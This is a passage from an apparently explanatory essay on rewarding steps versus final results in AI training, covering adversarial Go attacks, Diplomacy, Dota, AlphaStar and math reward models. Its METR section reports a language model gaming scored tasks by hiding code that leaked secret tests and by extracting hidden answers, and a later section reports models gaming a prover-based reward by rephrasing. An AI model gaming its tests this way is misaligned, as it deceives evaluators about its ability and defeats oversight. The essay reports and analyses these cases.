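*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained a new adversary against the result, and did this for nine rounds. In the third, they changed the type of network. KataGo and its rivals all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might evaluate whether a group is safe by a local method that fails when the group forms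 a ring. The researchers instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it to about the level of the best humans.

All three programs resisted old attacks much better than new ones. The table shows the results when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| **KataGo's own training on ring positions, May 2024** | 56% |
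| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 78% |

All three adversaries captured rings, but the rings differed in size and in what was inside them. People find these variations no harder than the original. The networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what rings have in common.

Tseng and colleagues also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions didn't change when he switched that rule on or off. The rule almost never affects a real game, so training on game results had taught the network little about it. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when it searched 512 positions per move, though deeper search stops it more easily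 than it stops ring attacks.

The convolutional design has been ruled out as the sole cause, which makes self-play training a plausible one. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, and they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. *ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, substantially lowered the ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44%, though not to zero. Defending also made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, gives a similar decline for the December 2023 KataGo, which lost 65% of games at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536.

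In late August 2026 KataGo's main training run switched to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. They base the networks' ratings on 2.1 million games between KataGo networks and warn that this may inflate the ratings slightly. The ratings can't show whether the new networks still misjudge rings of stones, because KataGo networks seldom build them against each other. Somebody would have to train a new adversary to find out.

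Human judgement played a limited but useful part in these repairs. Any amateur could have said that the ring was in danger, so rewarding moves that amateurs approve of would probably have discouraged this particular blunder. The developers instead used what people had noticed to decide where games should start, and let the results determine which moves were good from there. This exposes the program to positions it would never have reached alone, without putting human opinion into the reward.

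### Learning the wrong customs in Diplomacy

Because Go has two players and one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect policy would do at least as well as any opponent on average. With more players, or when players can gain by cooperating, there may be no policy that is safe against everyone, because the best action depends on the conventions the others follow, just as the safe side of the road to drive on depends on the country.

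Diplomacy is a board game of this kind. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and reveal their moves at the same time. Players can rarely get far unless others support their attacks or leave their borders alone. In the "no-press" version, players may not speak, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained a program called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy from scratch, with no human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where the same logic applies as in Go. In the full game, its play was incompatible with that of programs that had started from human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman strength in Diplomacy. Their evidence was indirect, because they tested DORA with programs that resembled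 human players rather than with people, but it suggests that seven copies of a program can settle on customs that work well among themselves and that other players don't understand.

A follow-up program from 2022, Diplodocus, learned from self-play too, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. In simplified form, it maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{result}] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

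Here $\tau$ is a policy trained to imitate people, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the program's policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

This penalty resembles the bonus for recognised moves that held back the imaginary Go program, but it serves a different purpose. A human opening in Go reflects a belief about how to win, which may be wrong. In Diplomacy, human habits also show how the other players are likely to act, so a program that ignores them trains for games unlike those it will play with people. The results of DORA's self-play games were genuine, but they were a poor guide to playing with humans.

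### When the result is a test score

Most work has no rule that defines success, so people measure success with tests, ratings, profits or exam marks, all of which are open to reward hacking.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses automatically scored software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another,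 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave those runs out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | Not given |

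METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observed that this rule put GPT-5.6 roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

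The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, because each row reflects a different human decision about which successes are real. People also have to define what the task allows and catch violations, since undetected cheating counts as success in every row. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. To judge the model's overall ability, METR used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had a legal right to review the report before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

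This was an evaluation, but developers also train models on automatically scored tasks. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 60% of the time, while a trick for reading the expected answers passes 95% of the time without solving the task. Rewarding passes would favour the trick. More data would only confirm that the trick passes more often, whereas it would help with a noisy comparison between two Go moves. A more capable system makes the problem worse because it can find tricks that a weaker one would miss. Some designers therefore want human approval to limit what a system learns from results, as in a method called MONA.

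### A result that defines success and one that stands in for it

In both the attack on KataGo that relied on passing and the theft of hidden test answers, a program got the recorded result in a way that nobody had intended, but only the Go program had done its task. It had won, at least under the rules in force, and its designers had asked it to do nothing else. The language model had not written the software, and passing the tests was only evidence that the software worked. That evidence became worthless once the model stole the answers.

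Many results fall between defining success and standing in for it. When a proof checker accepts one of AlphaProof's proofs, the theorem follows from the axioms. But somebody had to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematics into the checker's language, and if they left out a condition, the program may have proved something trivial. The checker's verdict is therefore ground truth for the statement as written, but only a proxy for success on the problem the mathematician had in mind.

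A designer can test whether a result can be trusted as ground truth by imagining that the program achieves it in the ugliest possible way and asking whether she would still reward it. A Go player who wins by a bizarre trick has still won, and the proper response is to learn the trick or change the rules. If a tutoring program raises exam marks by leaking the questions, the designer will want to take the reward back, but she can do so only if she finds out how the program raised the marks.

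## How can one result at the end teach a system which steps were good?

A final result doesn't show which steps produced it, even when nobody can fake the result. A program that loses a 150-move game of Go may have made only one bad move. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. It is the main practical argument for process rewards, because a teacher who scores every move correctly solves it directly. But researchers have also found ways to turn final results into scores for individual steps without human judgments of those steps. These methods work poorly when success is very rare, and in two video games human strategy helped to make up for this.

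### Less than a megabyte of results

When two sides are equally likely to win, the result of their game carries one bit of information, enough to settle one yes-or-no question. A more predictable result carries less. The results of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run therefore carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. At 150 moves per game, that is less than 0.007 bits per move.

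Human teachers can supply far more information than the single bit in a game's result. A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves, so a record of an expert's choice can carry up to 8 bits, and a record of a whole game of about 150 moves can carry up to about 1,200. A master who only marked each move as good or bad would supply up to 150 bits per game. Predictable choices and marks carry less information, and mistaken ones mislead, but teachers still supply much more than one bit.

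The problem is worse in longer games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team video game. It makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute match, which ends in a win or a loss.

The original AlphaGo gave every move of a game the same credit or blame, while AlphaGo Zero used its search to set a separate target for each move. Other methods can score individual steps without a search.

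### Learning from the next estimate

A player often knows that a game has turned against her long before she loses it. Temporal-difference learning, which Tesauro used to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon, makes use of such moments. The program's network estimates the expected result from any position. After each move, the program compares its estimate for the new position with its estimate for the previous one, and adjusts the network to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. In its simplest form, the correction to the network's weights $w$ is

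$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]\,\nabla_w V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the network's estimate for the position at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the size of the correction, and $\nabla_w V(s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that estimate. The method is named after the difference in square brackets.

Suppose a program loses a very short game, and its estimates along the way are these:

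| Position | Estimated chance of winning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.50 | |
| **After move 1** | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| **After move 2** | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| **After move 3** | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| **After move 4 (loss)** | 0 | −0.35 |

The changes add up to −0.50, which is the result minus the first estimate. A program that learned only from the result would treat all four moves as equally bad, whereas one that learned from the changes would treat moves 2 and 4 as the bad ones. In backgammon, an estimate can also fall because of an unlucky roll, but luck averages out over many games.

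An untrained network's estimates are meaningless, so at first the program learns reliable estimates only for positions near the end of a game. It can then use those estimates to evaluate earlier positions, and accurate estimates slowly spread back towards the opening. To speed this up, programmers usually apply each correction to earlier positions as well, with a weight that shrinks at every step back.

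Berner and colleagues used a similar method to train OpenAI Five to predict the winner of a match. They cut each match into 30-second segments, and only the last segment contained the result. For every other segment, the training target was the program's own prediction at the segment's end. In a 45-minute match, information about the result had to pass back through about 90 segments to reach the opening, but the predictions still became reasonably accurate.

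The predictions also served as scores for individual choices. Before a match of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing their characters, called heroes. When the human world champions made their first choice against OpenAI Five, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. In effect, the rise scored their choice as a 12-point mistake, with no expert needed to judge it. But the estimates came from games the program had played against itself, so they reflected its own strengths and weaknesses. It rated a hero called Earthshaker poorly because it had trouble using one of that hero's skills. A human team that could use the skill well would have had good reason to ignore the rating.

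### Playing on from a single step

Backgammon players used rollouts to compare openings, but rollouts can also score a single step if a program plays on from the positions before and after it. The same method works for mathematical reasoning. Suppose a language model writes a ten-step solution. If 8 of 16 fresh attempts to continue after step 4 reach the right answer, but only 2 of 16 do after step 5, step 5 was probably a mistake.

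*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used automatic labels of this kind to train a process reward model without human marking. Training the language model Mistral-7B on the resulting step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set. Both gains are measured against the model before this training, so they don't show how step scores compare with a reward for correct answers. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automatic step scores improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%.

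Rollouts take a lot of computation. The formula in the last section gives about 200 attempts per position to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, or 2,200 for the eleven positions in a ten-step solution. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses less computation. It trains a model to predict how likely a partial solution is to reach the right final answer, then uses changes in that probability from one step to the next to find the first error. This is close to the idea behind TD-Gammon and has the same weakness, which is that the scores are only as accurate as the predictions.

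A program also needs to be able to return to the same position. That is easy in a board game or an algebra problem, but a surgeon can't operate on the same patient 200 times from the same point.

### Adding up advantages

The difference that a rollout measures is the step's advantage, $A^\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that finishes the game. This policy doesn't have to be the one that chose the step, so a designer can score a program's moves by having a different, perhaps weaker, player continue from each one.

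It may seem that a program trained on a weaker player's chances could never become much better than that player. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 shows why this is wrong. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected final result of policy $\pi$ from the start of the game. Then for any two policies,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

On the right, $\pi$ chooses the moves and the advantages measure how each move changes $\mu$'s chance of winning. If $\mu$ wins 60% of its games and $\pi$ wins 80%, the advantages of $\pi$'s moves add up to 0.20 per game on average.

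The proof uses the same cancellation as the table of estimates above. On average, each advantage equals the change in $V^\mu$ from one position to the next. Over a whole game, the values in between cancel, which leaves the final result minus $\mu$'s expected result at the start:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[z - V^\mu(s_0)\big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

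Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the largest total advantage also wins most often. In the terms of the shaping theorem, this reward is the final result plus a potential-based bonus with potential $V^\mu$.

### When the best-looking step is not the best

The identity concerns the total advantage over a whole game, and a program that maximises each advantage separately can do much worse than one that maximises the total. Suppose a game has only two decisions, an opening move and a follow-up. Experts always open with move A and win 60% of their games. They would win 50% if they opened with move B. The best follow-up would raise the winning rate to 65% after A and to 80% after B, but the experts don't know either one.

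| Opening | Advantage of the opening | Advantage of the best follow-up | Total | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 65% |
| **B** | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 | 80% |

All the advantages in the table measure the experts' chances. A program that picks the step with the highest advantage each time opens with A, because 0 is better than −0.10, and then finds the better follow-up. It wins 65% of its games, more than the experts do. A program that maximises the total advantage accepts the loss of 0.10, gains 0.30 afterwards, and wins 80%.

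The experts' low score for B is accurate, because B lowers their own chances. The harm comes from treating that score as a final judgment of the move.

The program can also reach 80% through a procedure called policy iteration. It starts by picking the step that looks best in every position, including positions after B that it would not normally reach. Its new policy opens with A but includes the best follow-up to both openings. The designer then estimates the values again, with the improved program playing out the rest of each game. A now leads to a win in 65% of games and B in 80%, so in the next round the program switches to B. TD-Gammon did something similar throughout its training, since it always estimated values for its own current play.

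Policy iteration works here only because the program learned how to follow up B while it still preferred A. If it had never tried B, it would have stayed at 65% however often the designer remeasured the values. Maximising the total has a related difficulty. The program loses 0.10 at once and gains 0.30 later, so it still has to learn to connect an early step with a later reward. Scores based on a weaker player's chances shorten this delay but don't remove it. If the scores were based on a perfect player's chances, opening A would lose 0.15 immediately and B would lose nothing.

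### What did Jia and colleagues prove?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) used the identity in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* to prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, meaning that the policy with the highest total of these rewards is also the best policy under the original reward. The advantages can come from an expert, a beginner or a program that moves at random.

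In practice a designer only has estimates of the advantages, so the theorem puts a limit on the damage that errors can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the estimates and $H$ the number of steps. Let $C$ describe how well the data cover the possible steps: it is the largest ratio between how often any policy could take a step and how often that step appears in the data. If training finds a policy whose total estimated reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the highest possible, its expected result falls short of the best by at most

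$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

The proof also assumes that the learner knows how actions lead from one state to the next, as it would in a board game.

The guarantee can be weak even when the estimates are good. With ten steps, $C = 4$, and a typical error of one percentage point per step, so that $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the first term is 0.4. The program's win rate might then be 40 percentage points below the best policy's. This is a worst case, and real errors would partly cancel, but it shows how much the theorem depends on accurate estimates. For language models, $C$ can be enormous. If the state includes all the text written so far, nearly every state is unique, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states then becomes about as hard as covering every complete answer.

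Jia and colleagues also proved that the choice of measurement matters. Some designers reward each step with $Q^\mu$, the chance of success after the step, instead of the change in that chance. If experts in the example above won only 20% of the time after opening with B, the total advantage of B with its best follow-up would be $-0.40 + 0.60 = 0.20$, still higher than A's. Adding up the chances of success instead gives $0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25$ for A and only $0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00$ for B, so the program chooses A, which wins only 65% of the time. The chances don't cancel from step to step as the advantages do, so a strong position early in the game counts again at every later step. They constructed a case in which this error loses a third of the maximum possible reward.

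The paper's main theorem instead compares a dataset that gives the true reward for each step with one that gives only the total for each run. Jia and colleagues showed that a learner can recover usable step rewards from the totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from receipt totals if she had bought the items in enough different combinations. With good coverage, the extra data needed to learn from totals grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. The increase can still be large. In their bound, the error grows with $H^{3/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 could require 1,000 times as much data to reach the same error.

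The main theorem applies only to step rewards that are the true components of the total. It doesn't show whether human feedback is useful, because an expert's opinions of the steps may be wrong. It also adds little for Go, where the true reward for every move before the last is zero.

### A tutor who sometimes fails

In theory, any policy's advantages lead to the same best policy, but Setlur and colleagues found that some are much more useful than others. They trained Google's Gemma 2 language models on the MATH problems. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a score for each step, based on how much the step changed the chance that another model, which they called the prover, would finish the problem correctly. A separate network learned to predict these scores, so the team didn't have to run new rollouts for every step during training.

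The prover has to differ from the model in training, because ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the model's own advantages, and adding them again doesn't change the direction of training. The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. The advantages in a written solution always add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. If the prover fails from almost anywhere, nearly all of this total falls on the last step, when the right answer appears. The same happens with a prover that can still reach the right answer from almost any partial solution, because its chance of success stays near 100% until the model writes down a wrong answer. In both cases, the step scores add little to the final result.

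One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try $K$ times and keep a correct answer if it finds one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a good step raises $p$ from 10% to 20%:

| Attempts | Success before the step | Success after the step | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
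| **4** | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| **32** | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In this example, the step stands out most with four attempts. Setlur and colleagues also found in their experiments that four attempts worked better than two or 32 when they used the scores to choose between partial solutions from their smallest model.

Rewarding progress in this way raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over training on final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the training samples. The most useful prover for both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter model was the original 2-billion-parameter model. Both models soon solved the problems better than this prover did, but its scores kept helping them. A weaker model's chances of success can therefore guide a stronger model, as the identity suggests, as long as someone can check the final answers.

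However, the guarantee from Jia and colleagues doesn't fully apply to the team's method. Its update rule adds the prover's advantage for the current step, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the model's own chance of success, but ignores the prover's advantages for later steps. In the two-move example, a program that has learned both follow-ups would give A a score of 0.65 and B a score of $0.80 - 0.10\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were above 1.5, it would keep choosing A. Setlur and colleagues point out that using the prover's advantages alone would come close to imitation learning, and that the model's own results let it improve further.

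When the team used strong provers' chances of success directly as rewards, the models learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, because a capable prover could still solve the problem after each harmless step. This reward hacking happened even though every score came from correct final answers.

None of these methods requires a human to judge individual steps, which removes one common reason for using a process reward based on human strategy. There is still a reason to use one when no attempts succeed, because rollouts then provide no information about which steps were good.

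### When success is too rare to learn from

A lock with ten dials, each with four settings, has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. A program that learns only whether the lock opened needs about a million random attempts on average. If someone tells it whenever a dial is right, it needs about 40. When the program learns only from the final result, temporal differences, rollouts and advantages can't help until it first opens the lock, because every estimate is zero.

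Self-play avoids the worst of this, since one side usually wins. But when two beginners play a game of 20,000 decisions, the winner may have played barely better than the loser. People who know that gold buys weapons, or that towers guard the enemy's base, can save a program a lot of blind searching.

### Rewards for gold and towers

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building called the ancient in each other's base. Berner and colleagues rewarded OpenAI Five for winning and also for a list of events that human players generally consider good. The researchers drew up the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes.

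| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| **Winning the match** | 5 for every hero on the team |
| **Destroying an enemy barracks** | 6 for every hero on the team |
| **Destroying an outer tower** | 2.25 for every hero on the team |
| **Gaining 100 gold** | 0.6 for the hero |
| **Dying** | −1 for the hero |
| **Spending a second in the wrong part of the map** | −0.15 for the hero |

Destroying a barracks earned more than winning the match, which looks risky given the earlier arithmetic on bonuses for recognised moves. Two adjustments reduced the risk. The team shrank every reward except the one for winning as a match went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so a barracks was worth about 1.3 after half an hour. They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes, so two copies of the program gained nothing by letting each other collect gold. Berner and colleagues based the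 scheme loosely on potential-based shaping but noted that the guarantees of that method did not apply.

To see what the extra rewards contributed, the team ran a small-scale experiment that rewarded a program only for winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A program that acts randomly has a rating of 0, and a simple program with hand-written rules has a rating of about 100. The program that was trained only on results reached 155, so it consistently beat the hand-written one, which surprised the team. But it learned much more slowly than a program with the full set of rewards. It played the early part of a match less effectively and did better at coordinated fights near the end, when the result was closer in time.

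The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254, which was 99 points higher than the program trained only on winning. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra rewards, because the champion version also trained for ten months on far more computers. The experiment shows that human knowledge saved a great deal of training, but not whether a program trained only on winning would eventually have reached the same level or a higher one.

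OpenAI Five clearly surpassed the best human players, within some limits. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. It used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its item purchases followed hand-written rules. A second version, which the team trained from scratch in two months, won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

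This counts against the strong claim that agents cannot go beyond human knowledge if people decide which steps to reward. However, most of the rewards were for events that the game recorded, such as gaining gold or destroying towers. People chose which events to reward and by how much, but nobody judged individual moves, so the program was free to collect gold and destroy towers in ways that no expert would have recommended. It moved its heroes around the map more often than people do and took risks with badly wounded heroes that human players usually avoid.

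### Rewards for human build orders

DeepMind's AlphaStar received rewards much closer to a human-recognised strategy. It plays StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies, with only a partial view of each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes why learning from results alone goes wrong. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so it will go back to ground units before it learns what aircraft can do. The same problem kept the imaginary Go program from practising its novel line. The human bonus made the problem worse in Go, but human examples offered a way to avoid it in StarCraft because people had already worked out how to use aircraft.

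AlphaStar used human games in three ways. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalised for straying from the imitator's choices. In part of its training, it also received the build order from a randomly chosen human game (the first 20 buildings and units the player had made) and earned extra reward for following it. A similar reward covered everything the player had built during the game. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, and the program also trained without any assigned strategy. The designers wanted it to practise many human strategies, including unfashionable ones, so they didn't reward it for following the one experts liked best.

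The team tested these ingredients in a simplified setting with one map, one type of army and a limited amount of training.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| **None** | 149 |
| **Imitation only** | 936 |
| **Imitation, then reinforcement learning** | 1,020 |
| **The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator** | 1,400 |
| **The same, with build orders and other human statistics** | 1,540 |

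For comparison, the strongest of the game's built-in opponents that the team tested rated 603. By the paper's rating formula, the penalty's 380 points mean winning about 83% of games against the version without it, and the last 140 points mean winning about 64%. The final step both showed the program a human strategy and rewarded it for following that strategy, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reward. The program without human games might have improved with much longer training, but it did far worse than simple imitation. In Go, by contrast, the self-taught network overtook the imitator within a day. AlphaGo Zero could search ahead with perfect knowledge of the board, whereas AlphaStar had to choose among about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step without seeing everything its opponent did.

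AlphaStar did not surpass the best human players. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server when DeepMind (2019) announced it. Its ratings with the game's three types of army were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, all below the 6,336 of Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project. He said its control of its units was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". An earlier version had won all ten games in two series against Wünsch and another professional. However, that version had a wider view of the map and looser limits on its speed, and Wünsch was not playing his usual army.

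Vinyals and colleagues compared programs that were still well short of the best players, and did not repeat the comparison with the final program. A reward for human strategy is most likely to help at that earlier stage, so the results don't show whether the human rewards would have held AlphaStar back at a higher level.

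## What happens when language models are rewarded for steps or for answers?

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning step by step and then giving an answer. Its designers can reward the steps, the answer or both. The first experiments, in 2022 and 2023, favoured rewarding the steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the strongest reasoning models of the time with a reward based almost entirely on correct answers.

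### School arithmetic

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome reward in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and GSM8K, the set of school-level math word problems on which *Math-Shepherd* was later tested.

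One version of the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The other was given only five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and then trained on those with the right final answer, whether or not the steps were correct. The team repeated this for several rounds. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem and gave its most common answer.

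| | Trained on human solutions | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong final answers** | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| **Solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning** | 11.4% | 19.8% |

The two versions got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers made more reasoning mistakes. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but still gave the correct answer, 12. The size of the gap in reasoning errors is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The answer-trained version's error rate is 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

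Answers also took much less work to collect. A person writes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) for a final answer, but hundreds for a full solution.

The version trained on human solutions was an imitator, so this first comparison doesn't test a process reward. To test one, the team asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The team defined a major mistake as a false statement, or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. A process reward model trained on these marks then chose among the imitator's 96 solutions. This cut wrong answers to 14.1% and faulty reasoning to 3.5%.

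A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right did almost as well, with 14.8% and 4.4%. Its predictions agreed with the human marks on 85% of steps but with its own training labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so the reward model had learned to check steps without being trained to. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps in other domains can lead to highly rated results.

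### Competition mathematics

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with models built from GPT-4 and the harder problems of the MATH set. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could mark a step neutral if, for instance, it was valid but a poor suggestion.

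The process reward model learned to predict these labels. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single doubtful step can give a long solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

The team had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and let different methods choose one.

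| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| **Reward model trained on steps** | 78.2% |
| **Reward model trained on answers** | 72.4% |
| **Most common answer** | 69.6% |

These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage came from solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which differed from the training questions, the large step-trained model chose a correct solution for 72.9% and the answer-trained one for 63.8%.

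The experiment showed that step labels make a better judge, but Lightman and colleagues did not use the judge to train the solver, deliberately leaving reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) obscured this by announcing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also claimed a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method that kept reasoning closer to what people endorse also performed better. The experiment showed this only for choosing between finished solutions. A solver trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the experiment did not test for this.

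Neither experiment tests the claim that experts' hidden flaws hold a system back. The labels mostly marked whether a step was valid, and no correct solution needs an invalid step. The models were also weaker than the people checking them. Even the best model in the 2022 experiment failed on an eighth of the school problems, and the people checking it had a reference solution. MATH is harder for people; a computer science doctoral student scored about 40% on it, according to the 2021 paper that introduced it. Some labellers might therefore have struggled to solve the problems unaided, but finding the first error in a written solution is easier than producing a solution.

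### DeepSeek-R1 and the reward for answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from a language model trained only to predict text. It received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked mathematics answers against known ones and ran programming solutions on test cases, and no person or model judged the reasoning itself.

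DeepSeek's learning method, group relative policy optimization, compares a model's attempts at the same question with each other.

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. The program gives each solution a reward, $r_i$.
3. Each solution receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

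4. The model changes so that every token in a solution with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct solution gets a larger advantage when fewer solutions are correct. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.87. The method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

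The group's average replaces a separate network that estimates value, which saves a lot of computation. Credit assignment is as crude as in the original AlphaGo, because every line in a solution gets the same credit whether or not it helped. If all 16 solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which happens about 85% of the time when each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

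Over 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though it received no specific reward for doing either.

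Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models scored steps or answers. They said such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them to prevent this took computing power and complicated the work. In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they also objected to scoring steps because it is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.

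These complaints are mostly about the judge's reliability and cost, and better step labels would at least partly address them. The paper's other argument is closer to Silver and Sutton's.

### Did human reasoning hold the model back?

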